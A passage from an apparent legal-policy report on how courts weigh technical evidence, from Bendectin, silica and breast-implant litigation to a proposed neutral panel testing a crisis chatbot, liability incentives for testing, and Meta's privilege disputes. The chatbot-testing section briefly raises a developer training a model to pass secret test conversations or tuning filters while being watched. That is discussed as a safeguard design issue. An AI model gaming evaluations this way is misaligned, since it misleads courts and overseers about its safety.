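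Judges eventually overturned both awards, but too late to keep Bendectin available. The second reversal came in 1997, 14 years after Merrell Dow withdrew the drug because of the cost of lawsuits and insurance. The FDA had not found it unsafe. Later evidence suggests the appeals courts reached the right answer. In a 1994 meta-analysis of 27 studies, Paul McKeigue and colleagues found that women who had taken Bendectin were 0.95 times as likely as other women to have a baby with a birth defect (95% confidence interval: 0.88 to 1.04), which leaves little room for a harmful effect. The FDA approved a pill with the same two active ingredients in 2013.

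In *Bendectin on Trial* (1998), the law professor Joseph Sanders argued that the trials obscured how one-sided the science was, because each side called a few experts and jurors saw what looked like an even contest. The Cincinnati jury, unlike the others, considered causation before hearing about the company's conduct, which may also have affected the outcome. The families objected that this stripped the case of its human context. But evidence that a company behaved badly can make its product seem more dangerous than it is, as the leaked-gel memos may have done for implants. In a chatbot case, a judge could ask the jury to decide whether the chatbot contributed to a death before hearing that executives ignored a warning. That would keep the warning from prejudicing the decision on causation, but if the family lost on causation, the jury would never hear about the warning.

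### Silica and the mass-produced diagnoses

Questioning under oath worked much better in a dispute over silica, a mineral dust that can cause silicosis, a fatal lung-scarring disease. About 40 people filed silicosis claims in Mississippi courts in 2000, and more than 10,600 did in 2002. From public health data, Judge Janis Jack calculated that Mississippi should have about eight new cases a year. She called the surge in claims a "phantom epidemic" that nobody outside the legal system had noticed (Jack, 2005, *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*).

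A federal judge in Texas who was handling silicosis claims from more than 10,000 plaintiffs required each of them to submit a sworn fact sheet with the diagnosis and the doctor's name. RAND's *Diagnostic Abuse in Silica Litigation* (2009) reports that 12 doctors had diagnosed all 9,032 plaintiffs whose diagnoses were examined. Defense lawyers deposed one of the doctors, George Martindale. A screening company had paid him $35 for each of the 3,617 reports that diagnosed silicosis under his name. He testified that he had never meant to diagnose anyone. He had only read X-rays, as many as 159 in a day, and the company had added the diagnosis and stamped his signature.

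Martindale's testimony led Jack to order the other diagnosing doctors to testify in front of her. Before those hearings began, two more doctors said in depositions that they had never diagnosed silicosis, although reports with their names on them contained silicosis diagnoses. Jack then spent three days in February 2005 hearing from doctors and the screening companies. According to RAND, about two-thirds of the 6,757 plaintiffs one company had processed already had a diagnosis of asbestosis, a different lung disease. Law firms paid the screening companies only when a diagnosis was positive and the person became a client.

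Jack concluded that the claims "were manufactured for money" (quoted in Behrens and Schaecher, 2010, *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report*). But she formally excluded the doctors' testimony in only one case and sent 90 others back to state courts because she had no jurisdiction over them. The litigation collapsed anyway, largely because of what the doctors had said.

Cross-examination succeeded here because the key facts were about what particular people had done. A lawyer did not need to understand lung disease to ask Martindale whether he had seen his own report. Similar questions would work for a system card, such as who graded the transcripts, how many they read, and whether the person who approved the figure saw the results. This kind of questioning would also expose weak claims against developers if law firms began recruiting large numbers of chatbot users as plaintiffs.

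Few judges would have gone as far as Jack did. RAND interviewed more than 40 people, and leading lawyers among them considered it unprecedented to question doctors in front of the judge about all the plaintiffs. One defense firm also built an expensive database of claims, which it could afford because it represented many of the companies. Other defense lawyers had preferred to settle. If they had prevailed, the companies would have paid thousands of people based on reports that the doctors disowned.

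### How judges and jurors handle technical evidence

Research gives only limited support to the idea that judges should decide technical cases without juries, which the mixed verdicts on implants and Bendectin might suggest. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. Judge and jury agreed on which side should win in 78% of about 4,000 civil trials. Juries favored the plaintiff against the judge's view in 12% and the defendant in 10%, so they were only slightly more generous to plaintiffs than judges were.

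Agreement between a judge and jury doesn't show that either was right. If each case has a correct answer, one of them was wrong in the 22% of cases where they disagreed, so their error rates average at least 11%. The true average is higher if they were sometimes wrong together, which could easily happen in a technical case because both hear the same experts.

Experiments have found weaknesses in how jurors and judges evaluate research. In a 2009 study by Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez, 248 people eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert described his own research. They rated the research lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confounding factor or when the researcher could have biased the results. Judges may do little better. When Kovera and McAuliff gave similar descriptions to 144 Florida judges in an earlier study, the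 flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the research.

Jurors may also rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the testimony. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a trial about whether industrial chemicals had made a worker ill. Impressive credentials made the plaintiff's expert more persuasive when he used complicated language, but hardly mattered when he spoke plainly.

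Real juries have some advantages over the people in these experiments, who often decide alone after a short summary. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions for witnesses. Those jurors discussed the content of expert testimony and knew that each side had paid its own experts. Plain language and juror questions would help in an AI case too. But a juror who can't recognize a confounding factor needs someone to point it out. The opposing expert will do so, and will probably also criticize sound parts of the study.

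### Neutral experts and why judges seldom appoint them

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. The expert gives findings to both sides, and either side can depose the expert, call them at trial and cross-examine them. In most civil cases, the judge decides what share of the expert's fee each party pays. A judge can also appoint a special master to manage part of a case, such as the review of privileged tobacco documents in Minnesota. Or the judge can appoint a technical adviser, who helps the judge understand the evidence and usually does not testify.

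Courts tried two of these methods in the implant litigation. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had to decide whether to admit the plaintiffs' experts in about 70 cases. He appointed four technical advisers, whom the lawyers could question about their reports. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, generally accepted the methods of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists, but Jones excluded their testimony too, partly because none of the 16 studies they cited showed a large enough increase in risk.

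Oregon law, as Jones applied it, required the exposure to more than double the risk. If exposure multiplies a risk by *r*, it causes a share of (*r* − 1) ÷ *r* of the cases among exposed people, which exceeds one half only when *r* is above 2. In the earlier example of a chatbot that raises its users' suicide risk by 5%, the share is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 4.8%. The chatbot would cause 700 deaths a year, yet every family that relied only on this statistic would lose. A family would need evidence about the individual, such as the conversations themselves. A court could decide every such case correctly under the law and still leave the public thinking the chatbot was harmless.

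Judge Sam Pointer managed about 27,000 federal implant cases. Lawyers for the women asked him for a national panel because they feared that a series of local panels would overwhelm them. He appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist under Rule 706. He asked them to review the research and say whether other reasonable scientists might disagree with their conclusions. Pointer had their testimony recorded on video so that it could be used in trials around the country.

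Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) studied both efforts in *Neutral Science Panels* for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. They judged the scientific reports to be of very high quality but found the process slow and expensive. The two sides gave Pointer's panel more than 35 feet of paper. The panel cost about $940,000, and the parties paid about $1.16 million more for lawyers to represent the scientists. Together, that was about $78 for each of the 27,000 cases, whereas Jones's advisers cost $76,000, or roughly $1,100 a case.

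Neutrality was also hard to maintain. The people who chose Pointer's panel spent about half their time checking for conflicts of interest. Even so, one member, Peter Tugwell, accepted $750 from Bristol-Myers Squibb, a former implant maker, while serving. The Los Angeles Times article *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe* reports that Pointer took some of the blame because his instructions had been unclear. He kept the report but let the plaintiffs' lawyers question Tugwell at length about the payment.

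Not every court used the panel's work. In January 1999 a federal jury in Washington, D.C., awarded $10 million to a woman who blamed her implants for scleroderma. The judge had not let the jurors hear the panel's findings and later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

Judges rarely appoint neutral experts. When Cecil and Willging surveyed federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about one in five had ever done so, and about half of those had done so only once. Many thought the procedure suited only extraordinary cases. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, attributes judges' reluctance partly to respect for the adversarial system. One good reason for that respect is that a single neutral expert's mistake could decide a case, since judges in the survey reported that outcomes almost always matched the expert's advice. A national panel's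 mistake could decide thousands of cases, whereas with separate trials some juries could still get the answer right.

### The C8 Science Panel

The two sides in a pollution case agreed to let scientists settle the main question. DuPont had released C8 (also known as PFOA), a chemical used to make Teflon, into the air and the Ohio River near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It reached drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio, and residents sued. Under a settlement that a state court approved in February 2005, the parties jointly chose three epidemiologists, and DuPont paid for their research.

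The panel had to decide whether C8 had a "probable link" to any human disease, meaning that a link was more likely than not. The settlement made the answer binding. If the panel found a link, DuPont could not dispute in later lawsuits that C8 can cause that disease, though it could still deny having caused a particular person's illness. If the panel found none, residents could not sue over that disease.

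Pointer's panel had mostly reviewed existing research, but little existed on C8, so these epidemiologists carried out 11 studies of their own. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and health information. For many of them, the epidemiologists estimated past exposure from the factory's emissions, a model of how the chemical moved through air and water, and each person's address history. The estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the levels measured in residents' blood. They also checked reported illnesses against medical records.

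By 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. It found no probable link to many others, including 19 other types of cancer. A plaintiffs' lawyer said the findings required DuPont to spend up to $235 million on medical monitoring (Claims Journal, 2012). About 3,500 people with the linked diseases sued. DuPont lost the first few trials, and in 2017 it and its former subsidiary Chemours settled the cases for about $671 million.

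Later research has supported some of the six links better than others. *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by all three former panel members, describes the evidence as somewhat stronger for kidney cancer and weaker for thyroid disease. It describes the human evidence overall as still limited. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, relying mainly on animal experiments and evidence of how it affects human cells.

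A weaker link does not prove that the panel made an error, because "more likely than not" is a lower standard than scientists normally use. If each of the six links had a 75% chance of being real, one or two would probably turn out to be wrong. The parties accepted that risk to get an answer. Residents whose diseases were not on the list bore part of it, because they gave up their right to sue over those diseases even if researchers later found a link.

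| Experts | Who chose them | Work | Time | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon advisers | Judge, with a medical professor's help | Reviewed the parties' experts | About 4 months | Both sides |
| National implant panel | Judge, with a selection panel's help | Reviewed published research | Over 3 years, including testimony | Mostly the courts; both sides paid for testimony and lawyers |
| C8 Science Panel | Both sides | Did 11 new studies | About 7 years | DuPont |

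### Testing a disputed AI model

In the fictional crisis chatbot case, a neutral panel could run the test that neither side has run. The judge might appoint an expert in testing AI models, a statistician and a psychiatrist who treats suicidal patients. Their question should be narrow, such as how often the chatbot replied unsafely to users in crisis when tested exactly as the public used it on a certain date. Finding neutral experts could be the hardest part. Hooper and colleagues report that ties to manufacturers made neutral toxicologists hard to find, and independent AI experts are scarce too.

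A protective order would let the panel use the model without making it public. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and give the panel a private connection to a frozen copy, along with the original instructions and filters. At the start, the panel would record a digital fingerprint of the files so it could later check that nobody had changed them. The order would bar panel members from using what they learned for other work. It should also stop the developer's staff from watching the prompts as they arrive, because the staff might adjust a filter in response.

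Both sides would comment on the test plan before testing began. The panel would draw a random sample of real crisis conversations from the user logs to learn how long they are and what people say, then write simulated conversations to match. If it used AI software to find the crisis conversations, it would need to check a sample of the conversations the software hadn't flagged. Clinicians would grade the replies without knowing which side had proposed each prompt. The panel would send both sides the transcripts and grades, and lawyers could then question its members under oath. It could file its conclusions publicly and keep sensitive conversations under seal.

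The cost depends mainly on the precision required. To measure a failure rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the panel would need about

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,500

independent conversations. If two clinicians spent ten minutes each on every conversation, grading would take about 3,200 hours and cost roughly $630,000 at $200 an hour. One family could hardly pay half of that. Split among the 33 coordinated ChatGPT cases, it would come to about $19,000 a case before the developer paid anything. The panel could save money by having an AI model grade everything and clinicians check a large sample, but it would have to measure the grading model's errors first.

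To find out whether unsafe replies increase suicides, a panel would need a study more like the C8 research. That study would take years and require very private information about people who never joined the lawsuit.

Even the simpler test would be hard to finish before the next release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after publishing its system card for GPT-6 Astra. The Oregon advisers, who only read reports and heard arguments, needed about four months. Most members of Pointer's panel thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines, but a developer might release several models in that time.

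The delay matters more when a judge has to decide whether the current chatbot needs new safeguards than when a family seeks compensation, because the family's case is about the version their relative used. Courts could save time by keeping a list of experts they had screened for conflicts of interest, as one member of Pointer's panel suggested. Once a panel had written and checked its test, it could run the test on a new version within days or weeks. It would have to keep some of the test conversations secret from both sides, because a developer that had seen them all could train the next model to pass.

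## How the threat of lawsuits changes testing and record-keeping

Lawyers can obtain in discovery only what a company has measured or written down, and the company decides what to measure and write down knowing that someone may sue it. The threat of a lawsuit could make an AI developer look harder for dangers in its models or avoid finding them. If the second effect is strong, more lawsuits could leave courts with less evidence.

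### Why liability should encourage testing

The economic argument for liability is that a company will spend money to prevent harm if it would have to pay for that harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard version. A company spends *x* on care, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident that causes harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the company pays for both its own care and any harm, so it has a reason to minimize that same total. If $1 million of extra testing would prevent $3 million of expected harm, the company saves money by testing.

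Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. This leads to the same level of care as strict liability, provided that courts know what the right level is and can tell whether the developer reached it. A jury can judge whether a developer ignored a failed test, but will struggle to decide whether it should have invented a better one. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behavior that negligence law may fail to control. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer pays for the harm it causes without the court having to decide what it should have done.

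Deterrence also requires that victims win and that the company can pay. If a company pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm *h* it causes, Shavell's formula sets damages at *h*/*q*, which is five times the harm if one victim in five wins. Raising damages doesn't help if the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Shavell also cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance could compensate people more cheaply, so he concludes that liability must be justified largely by the risk it reduces.

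In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to advanced AI. He compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for injuries they cause even if they were careful. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current US law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would fill both gaps and require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

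Weil's most unusual proposal concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Writing for LawAI, a research institute, he suggests adding punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose an AI agent does $2 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm was $10 million, so in a simplified version of the proposal the developer would pay $12 million. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the developer should pay $102 million. No expert could tell a court with any confidence which figure was right, a difficulty Weil acknowledges. American courts also have no precedent for punishing a company for a harm that did not happen.

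Near-miss damages could change what developers fix, sometimes for the worse. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants courts to impose the heaviest punishment for accidents whose prevention would also reduce that risk. He also accepts that liability can't cover every harm. For example, if one developer's progress makes its rivals hurry and take less care, no victim can sensibly sue the first developer.

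### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that liability can discourage safety research. Wagner found that more than 80% of the chemicals then on sale had no research on their toxicity. A plaintiff who blames a chemical for a cancer must produce scientific evidence that it can cause that cancer, but the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do the research. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it studies its product and finds a hazard, it gives plaintiffs' lawyers the evidence they lacked, and so faces a "penalty for knowledge".

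Careful research doesn't reliably protect the company either. Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did the best research possible at the time and still missed a danger, but others do not.

Wagner distinguishes dangers that nobody can measure from those that nobody has bothered to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, which no manufacturer could reasonably test. But a manufacturer could have paid for a basic animal study. Courts make the plaintiff bear the consequences of missing evidence in both cases, and Wagner objects only when the manufacturer could have produced it.

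Wagner also criticizes Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which argues that strict liability leads companies to learn the right amount about their risks. In her view, Shavell assumed that plaintiffs could prove their cases with information from sources other than the company. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but plaintiffs still have to prove causation. If only the company could have done the necessary research, it can escape liability by not doing it.

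Who is right about AI depends on how much outsiders can discover without the developer's help. Anyone can test a public chatbot, and the transcript of a harmful conversation may survive on the user's phone. A developer that refuses to test long conversations can't stop Transluce from testing them. Wagner excludes harms that appear immediately from her argument, because victims can usually trace those to the product. Her argument fits gradual harms and internal models better, because outsiders can't easily measure whether months of chatbot use make people more depressed, and they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally.

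Requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products' risks can lead them to test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled companies that could pay to learn how dangerous their products were. If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may simply not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company can't hide a bad result, so it has less reason to test.

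In a simple version, a developer thinks a test is equally likely to go well or badly. Publishing a good result would raise its profits by $10 million, and publishing a bad one would lower them by $8 million. Under mandatory disclosure, the test is worth 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $8 million = $1 million. Under voluntary disclosure, staying silent costs the developer $2 million in lost sales, whether it got a bad result or did not test. Testing gives it an even chance of gaining $10 million instead of losing $2 million, so the test is worth 0.5 × ($10 million + $2 million) = $6 million. The developer would therefore run a test that costs $3 million only if disclosure were voluntary.

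Either disclosure rule can be better for society in this model, depending on whether the extra tests are worth more than the results that stay hidden. The same holds under negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because customers expect full compensation and so don't need to know the risk. Full compensation is a reasonable assumption for a broken appliance, but not for a death, because no payment can fully compensate the person who died.

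Regulators could solve the problem by requiring tests as well as disclosure, but they would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules made bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

### What testing costs one developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot that has a serious flaw with probability 0.3. If the flaw goes unfixed, someone sues successfully with probability 0.2. The jury awards $50 million if the developer did not know about the flaw and $200 million, including punitive damages, if it did. Testing costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and fixing it costs $20 million.

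| Developer's choice | Expected cost | Expected cost if failing to test also brings $200 million in damages |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0.3 × 0.2 × $50 million = $3 million | 0.3 × 0.2 × $200 million = $12 million |
| Test, and fix any flaw | $1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million | $7 million |
| Test, but ignore any flaw | $1 million + 0.3 × 0.2 × $200 million = $13 million | $13 million |

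Under the first set of rules, the developer saves $4 million by not testing. If juries punish a failure to test as severely as a failure to act on a known flaw, testing and fixing becomes the cheapest choice. This happens once damages for failing to test exceed about $117 million, so they don't have to reach $200 million.

Higher damages for developers that knew about a flaw encourage them to fix the flaws they find, but also give them a reason not to test. Once the developer has found the flaw, ignoring it means a 20% chance of paying $200 million, or $40 million on average, so it pays $20 million for the fix. If damages were $50 million whether or not it knew, ignoring the flaw would cost only $10 million on average, and the developer would leave it in place.

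The developer's savings come at other people's expense. If an unfixed flaw always does $50 million of harm, the expected harm without testing is $15 million, so spending $7 million to prevent it is worthwhile. The developer ignores most of that harm because only one flaw in five leads to a successful suit. Shavell's formula would raise damages to $250 million, and a developer that didn't test would then expect to pay the full $15 million.

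The example leaves out most other reasons to test. Testing may help a developer find bugs that annoy customers, win business from hospitals or banks, or satisfy a regulator. Its staff may also want to avoid hurting people. Evidence of careful testing can also help the developer defend a negligence case.

In practice, developers can rarely choose between complete knowledge and complete ignorance of a system's flaws. Even without running tests, they learn about problems from user complaints, employees, and tests published by outsiders. A jury may decide that a developer that had received many warnings knew enough. Tests also miss flaws, and fixes often work only partly.

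The model understates the advantage of not testing because it assumes the plaintiff is equally likely to win whether or not the developer tested. If the developer's own test would have been the best evidence, the plaintiff's chance might fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without it, and not testing would cost only $1.5 million.

### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

The most detailed evidence of lawyers influencing safety research at a technology company comes from Meta. The company develops AI models, but this research was mostly about how its social media apps affect teenagers.

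The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in discovery, then demanded them back because they described its lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them in private and ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not withhold them. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarizes messages that Meta researchers exchanged between November 2022 and July 2023, when the company already faced the federal social media suits.

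In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit".

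She held that the crime-fraud exception applied. In the District, the exception also covers other misconduct that undermines the adversarial system. But she found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct, and she expressly left open whether it had.

Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused the company of trying to use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July an appeals court declined to overrule her. Meta had to meet a high bar, showing that the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion (MLex, 2026, *DC Court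 of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*), so the decision did not mean that the appeals judges agreed with her.

In January 2026, two California courts considered the same four documents and reached opposite results. In the federal cases, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang agreed that privilege can't protect advice to destroy evidence, but found that nobody had destroyed any. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes his reasoning. The first two documents discussed changing the wording of a proposal for the MYST study, but the researchers didn't change it. The third recorded a discussion with lawyers about redesigning the study. The fourth involved slides that did change, but Meta said it still had the earlier versions.

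Kang ordered Meta to produce those earlier versions so the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones. He warned that his ruling depended on the earlier versions existing. The state attorneys general tried again, and in May he made Meta produce the original slide deck but kept the lawyers' messages privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

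The courts applied different standards of proof and had different evidence. Williams needed only probable cause, but federal courts in the western states require a preponderance of the evidence. Kang also had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider.

The court in the California state cases gave the advice more protection. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the court's ruling that privilege covers advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities", how to describe findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could tell a jury that Meta had redirected or withheld research, but could not reveal legal advice that might explain why.

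Comparing versions can show what someone changed in a document, but it can't recover the results of a study that a company redesigned or never ran. If Meta had dropped a question about self-harm from a survey, the plaintiffs could see from an earlier draft that the question was missing, but nobody would know how teenagers would have answered it.

A third judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was less willing to treat such advice as legal. During the states' trial against Meta in August 2026, she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which privilege does not protect. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that this followed a dispute over testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who alleges that in-house lawyers pushed him to change his findings. The states wanted to call him as a witness,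 and Meta wanted to block his testimony about his conversations with the lawyers.

Gonzalez Rogers decided to assess each conversation separately. She added that if a lawyer's privileged advice led to changes in a report, the researcher could still testify about what the original version had contained. But she doubted that Sattizahn's work was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about Instagram and Facebook. The states settled with Meta soon afterwards.

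The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in a brief supporting Meta's appeal in the District that Williams's approach would endanger ordinary legal advice. Its examples of such advice include lawyers training managers to avoid creating damaging documents and a guide to avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". Lawyers warn employees that writing "this is negligence" in their notes could create a "smoking gun".

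Some of this advice makes records more accurate, since an engineer's guess is not the company's conclusion. But it could also lead an engineer to leave a well-founded worry out of an email. The brief doesn't show how often that happens, but it shows that business groups consider it normal for the threat of a lawsuit to affect what employees write.

### Disappearing messages

Employees can also discuss a problem in messages that delete themselves. OpenAI accuses xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of doing this systematically. OpenAI made the accusation in a Texas antitrust case in which xAI and Musk's social media company X are suing OpenAI and Apple, so it has an interest in making xAI look bad.

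OpenAI (2026) alleged in a February court filing that employees at every level of xAI were told to use messaging apps that automatically delete messages within a week. It relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works for OpenAI. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal. He also said that he and Musk used Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, and that Musk set their messages to delete within a week. "The more sensitive the information", he said, the sooner the messages disappeared. He didn't recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in another case.

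OpenAI asked X and xAI to admit that their staff had used such apps for relevant messages. The companies denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that this proved nothing, because the messages would have vanished. In May, OpenAI said the plaintiffs had produced only 10 emails by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his messages from Signal or XChat, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). The sworn statement concerns business strategy, finances and how xAI's chatbot compared with its rivals, and does not describe anyone deleting safety test results.

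In Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter in 2022, a Delaware judge concluded that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. In the US government's case against Google over its search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticized the company in 2024 for trying to avoid a paper trail. Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and the company left employees to decide which ones to save. Mehta did not punish Google for this, because doing so would not have changed his decision, but he warned that the company might not escape punishment next time.

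OpenAI's own record-keeping is also in dispute because news publishers want the court in New York to penalize it for deleting ChatGPT logs. Both accusations may be true.

### Evidence from AI developers

There is little direct evidence that AI developers avoid safety tests because they fear lawsuits, and no court has found that one did. Such evidence is most likely to appear in the lawsuits over injuries from chatbots, which are still at an early stage.

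Some public evidence suggests that companies can keep investigating harms after they are sued. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued it, OpenAI reported new tests of how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. It also estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A lawyer trying to keep the company from learning about such risks would have blocked that estimate. OpenAI also introduced parental controls that autumn, and Character.AI, which several families had sued, stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

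Deterrence theory predicts improvements like these, but their timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused them. Newspapers, lawmakers and regulators were pressing both companies at the same time. A company that already faces a lawsuit also gains less from staying ignorant of a danger, because the plaintiffs have told it about the danger.

Plaintiffs have used OpenAI's disclosures against it. The Raines used its test results for GPT-4o, and eight states used its admissions about the Hugging Face incident. This is the penalty for knowledge that Wagner describes, though no court has yet imposed it on OpenAI. If developers responded by publishing fewer bad results, outsiders might notice that system cards were getting shorter, but they would have more trouble noticing if developers had stopped running the tests.

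The closest example of lawyers controlling tests of an AI product is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday withheld bias audits of its hiring software, arguing that they were privileged because its lawyers had directed them. If the court let Workday keep the results secret, the effect on the plaintiffs would be similar to Workday never having run the audits.

### Changing what companies have to gain from ignorance

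Courts or legislatures could make developers responsible for what they should have tested. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes that tort law require companies to rigorously investigate the widespread harms they may be causing. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a court makes a company that failed to investigate a danger pay for research into it. The C8 Science Panel in West Virginia was similar, although DuPont had agreed to it in a settlement.

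American law already contains part of this duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had to test their products. But a plaintiff who proves that a developer failed to test still has to show that the test would have revealed the danger and prevented the injury. A court could ease that burden by presuming causation unless the developer disproves it, but the developer would then sometimes pay for injuries that its chatbot did not cause.

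A duty to test would also reduce accountability somewhat if it were a fixed list. A developer that had passed every test on the list could tell a jury that it had done all the law required, even if it suspected a danger that the list didn't cover. If the duty were vague, a lawyer could argue after any injury that one more test might have revealed the danger. Shavell notes that uncertainty about the legal standard can make companies take excessive care, which here could mean running many cheap tests that would look good in court.

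Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after their injury to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a developer might delay a new safeguard for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. But the rule also means that jurors may never hear how easily the developer fixed the problem. They can hear about the fix for other purposes, for example if the developer claims that no safer design was possible. Because the rule covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury, a safeguard added after one user's death could be evidence in a case brought by someone harmed after it was added.

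California has a similar rule, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict-liability claims. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep evidence of one improvement out of court. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to show a jury the safeguards the company added later, at least on their strict-liability counts. If the court's reasoning was right, Rule 407 excludes useful evidence for little benefit. Neither rule does much to protect the test that led to the repair, because many courts treat an investigation as separate from the repair.

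Aviation and medicine protect some safety reports more fully. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to a program run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, and lawyers suing over a crash can use the facts its investigators gathered as evidence, but not its conclusions about the cause. In medicine, a 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of errors to patient safety organizations without making those analyses available to plaintiffs, who can still obtain the patient's medical records.

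A similar law could protect an AI developer's analysis of an incident while leaving its logs and test results open to discovery. The families would lose the developer's frankest account of what went wrong and would have to pay experts to reconstruct it. Protecting the test results too would do much more harm. In the worked example, if plaintiffs could never use the developer's test to prove it knew about the flaw, damages would stay at $50 million. Testing and ignoring the flaw would then cost $4 million, still more than the $3 million for not testing.

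With protection, a developer that had other reasons to test might decide to do so. If testing also saved it $2 million by catching ordinary bugs, testing and ignoring the flaw would cost only $2 million and become the cheapest choice. The law would then have produced a test but no repair, which helps the public only if someone outside the company can see the result and demand a fix. Aviation avoids this problem partly because protecting a pilot who admits a mistake does not protect the airline from its passengers' lawsuits, whereas a law that shielded an AI developer would protect the company itself.

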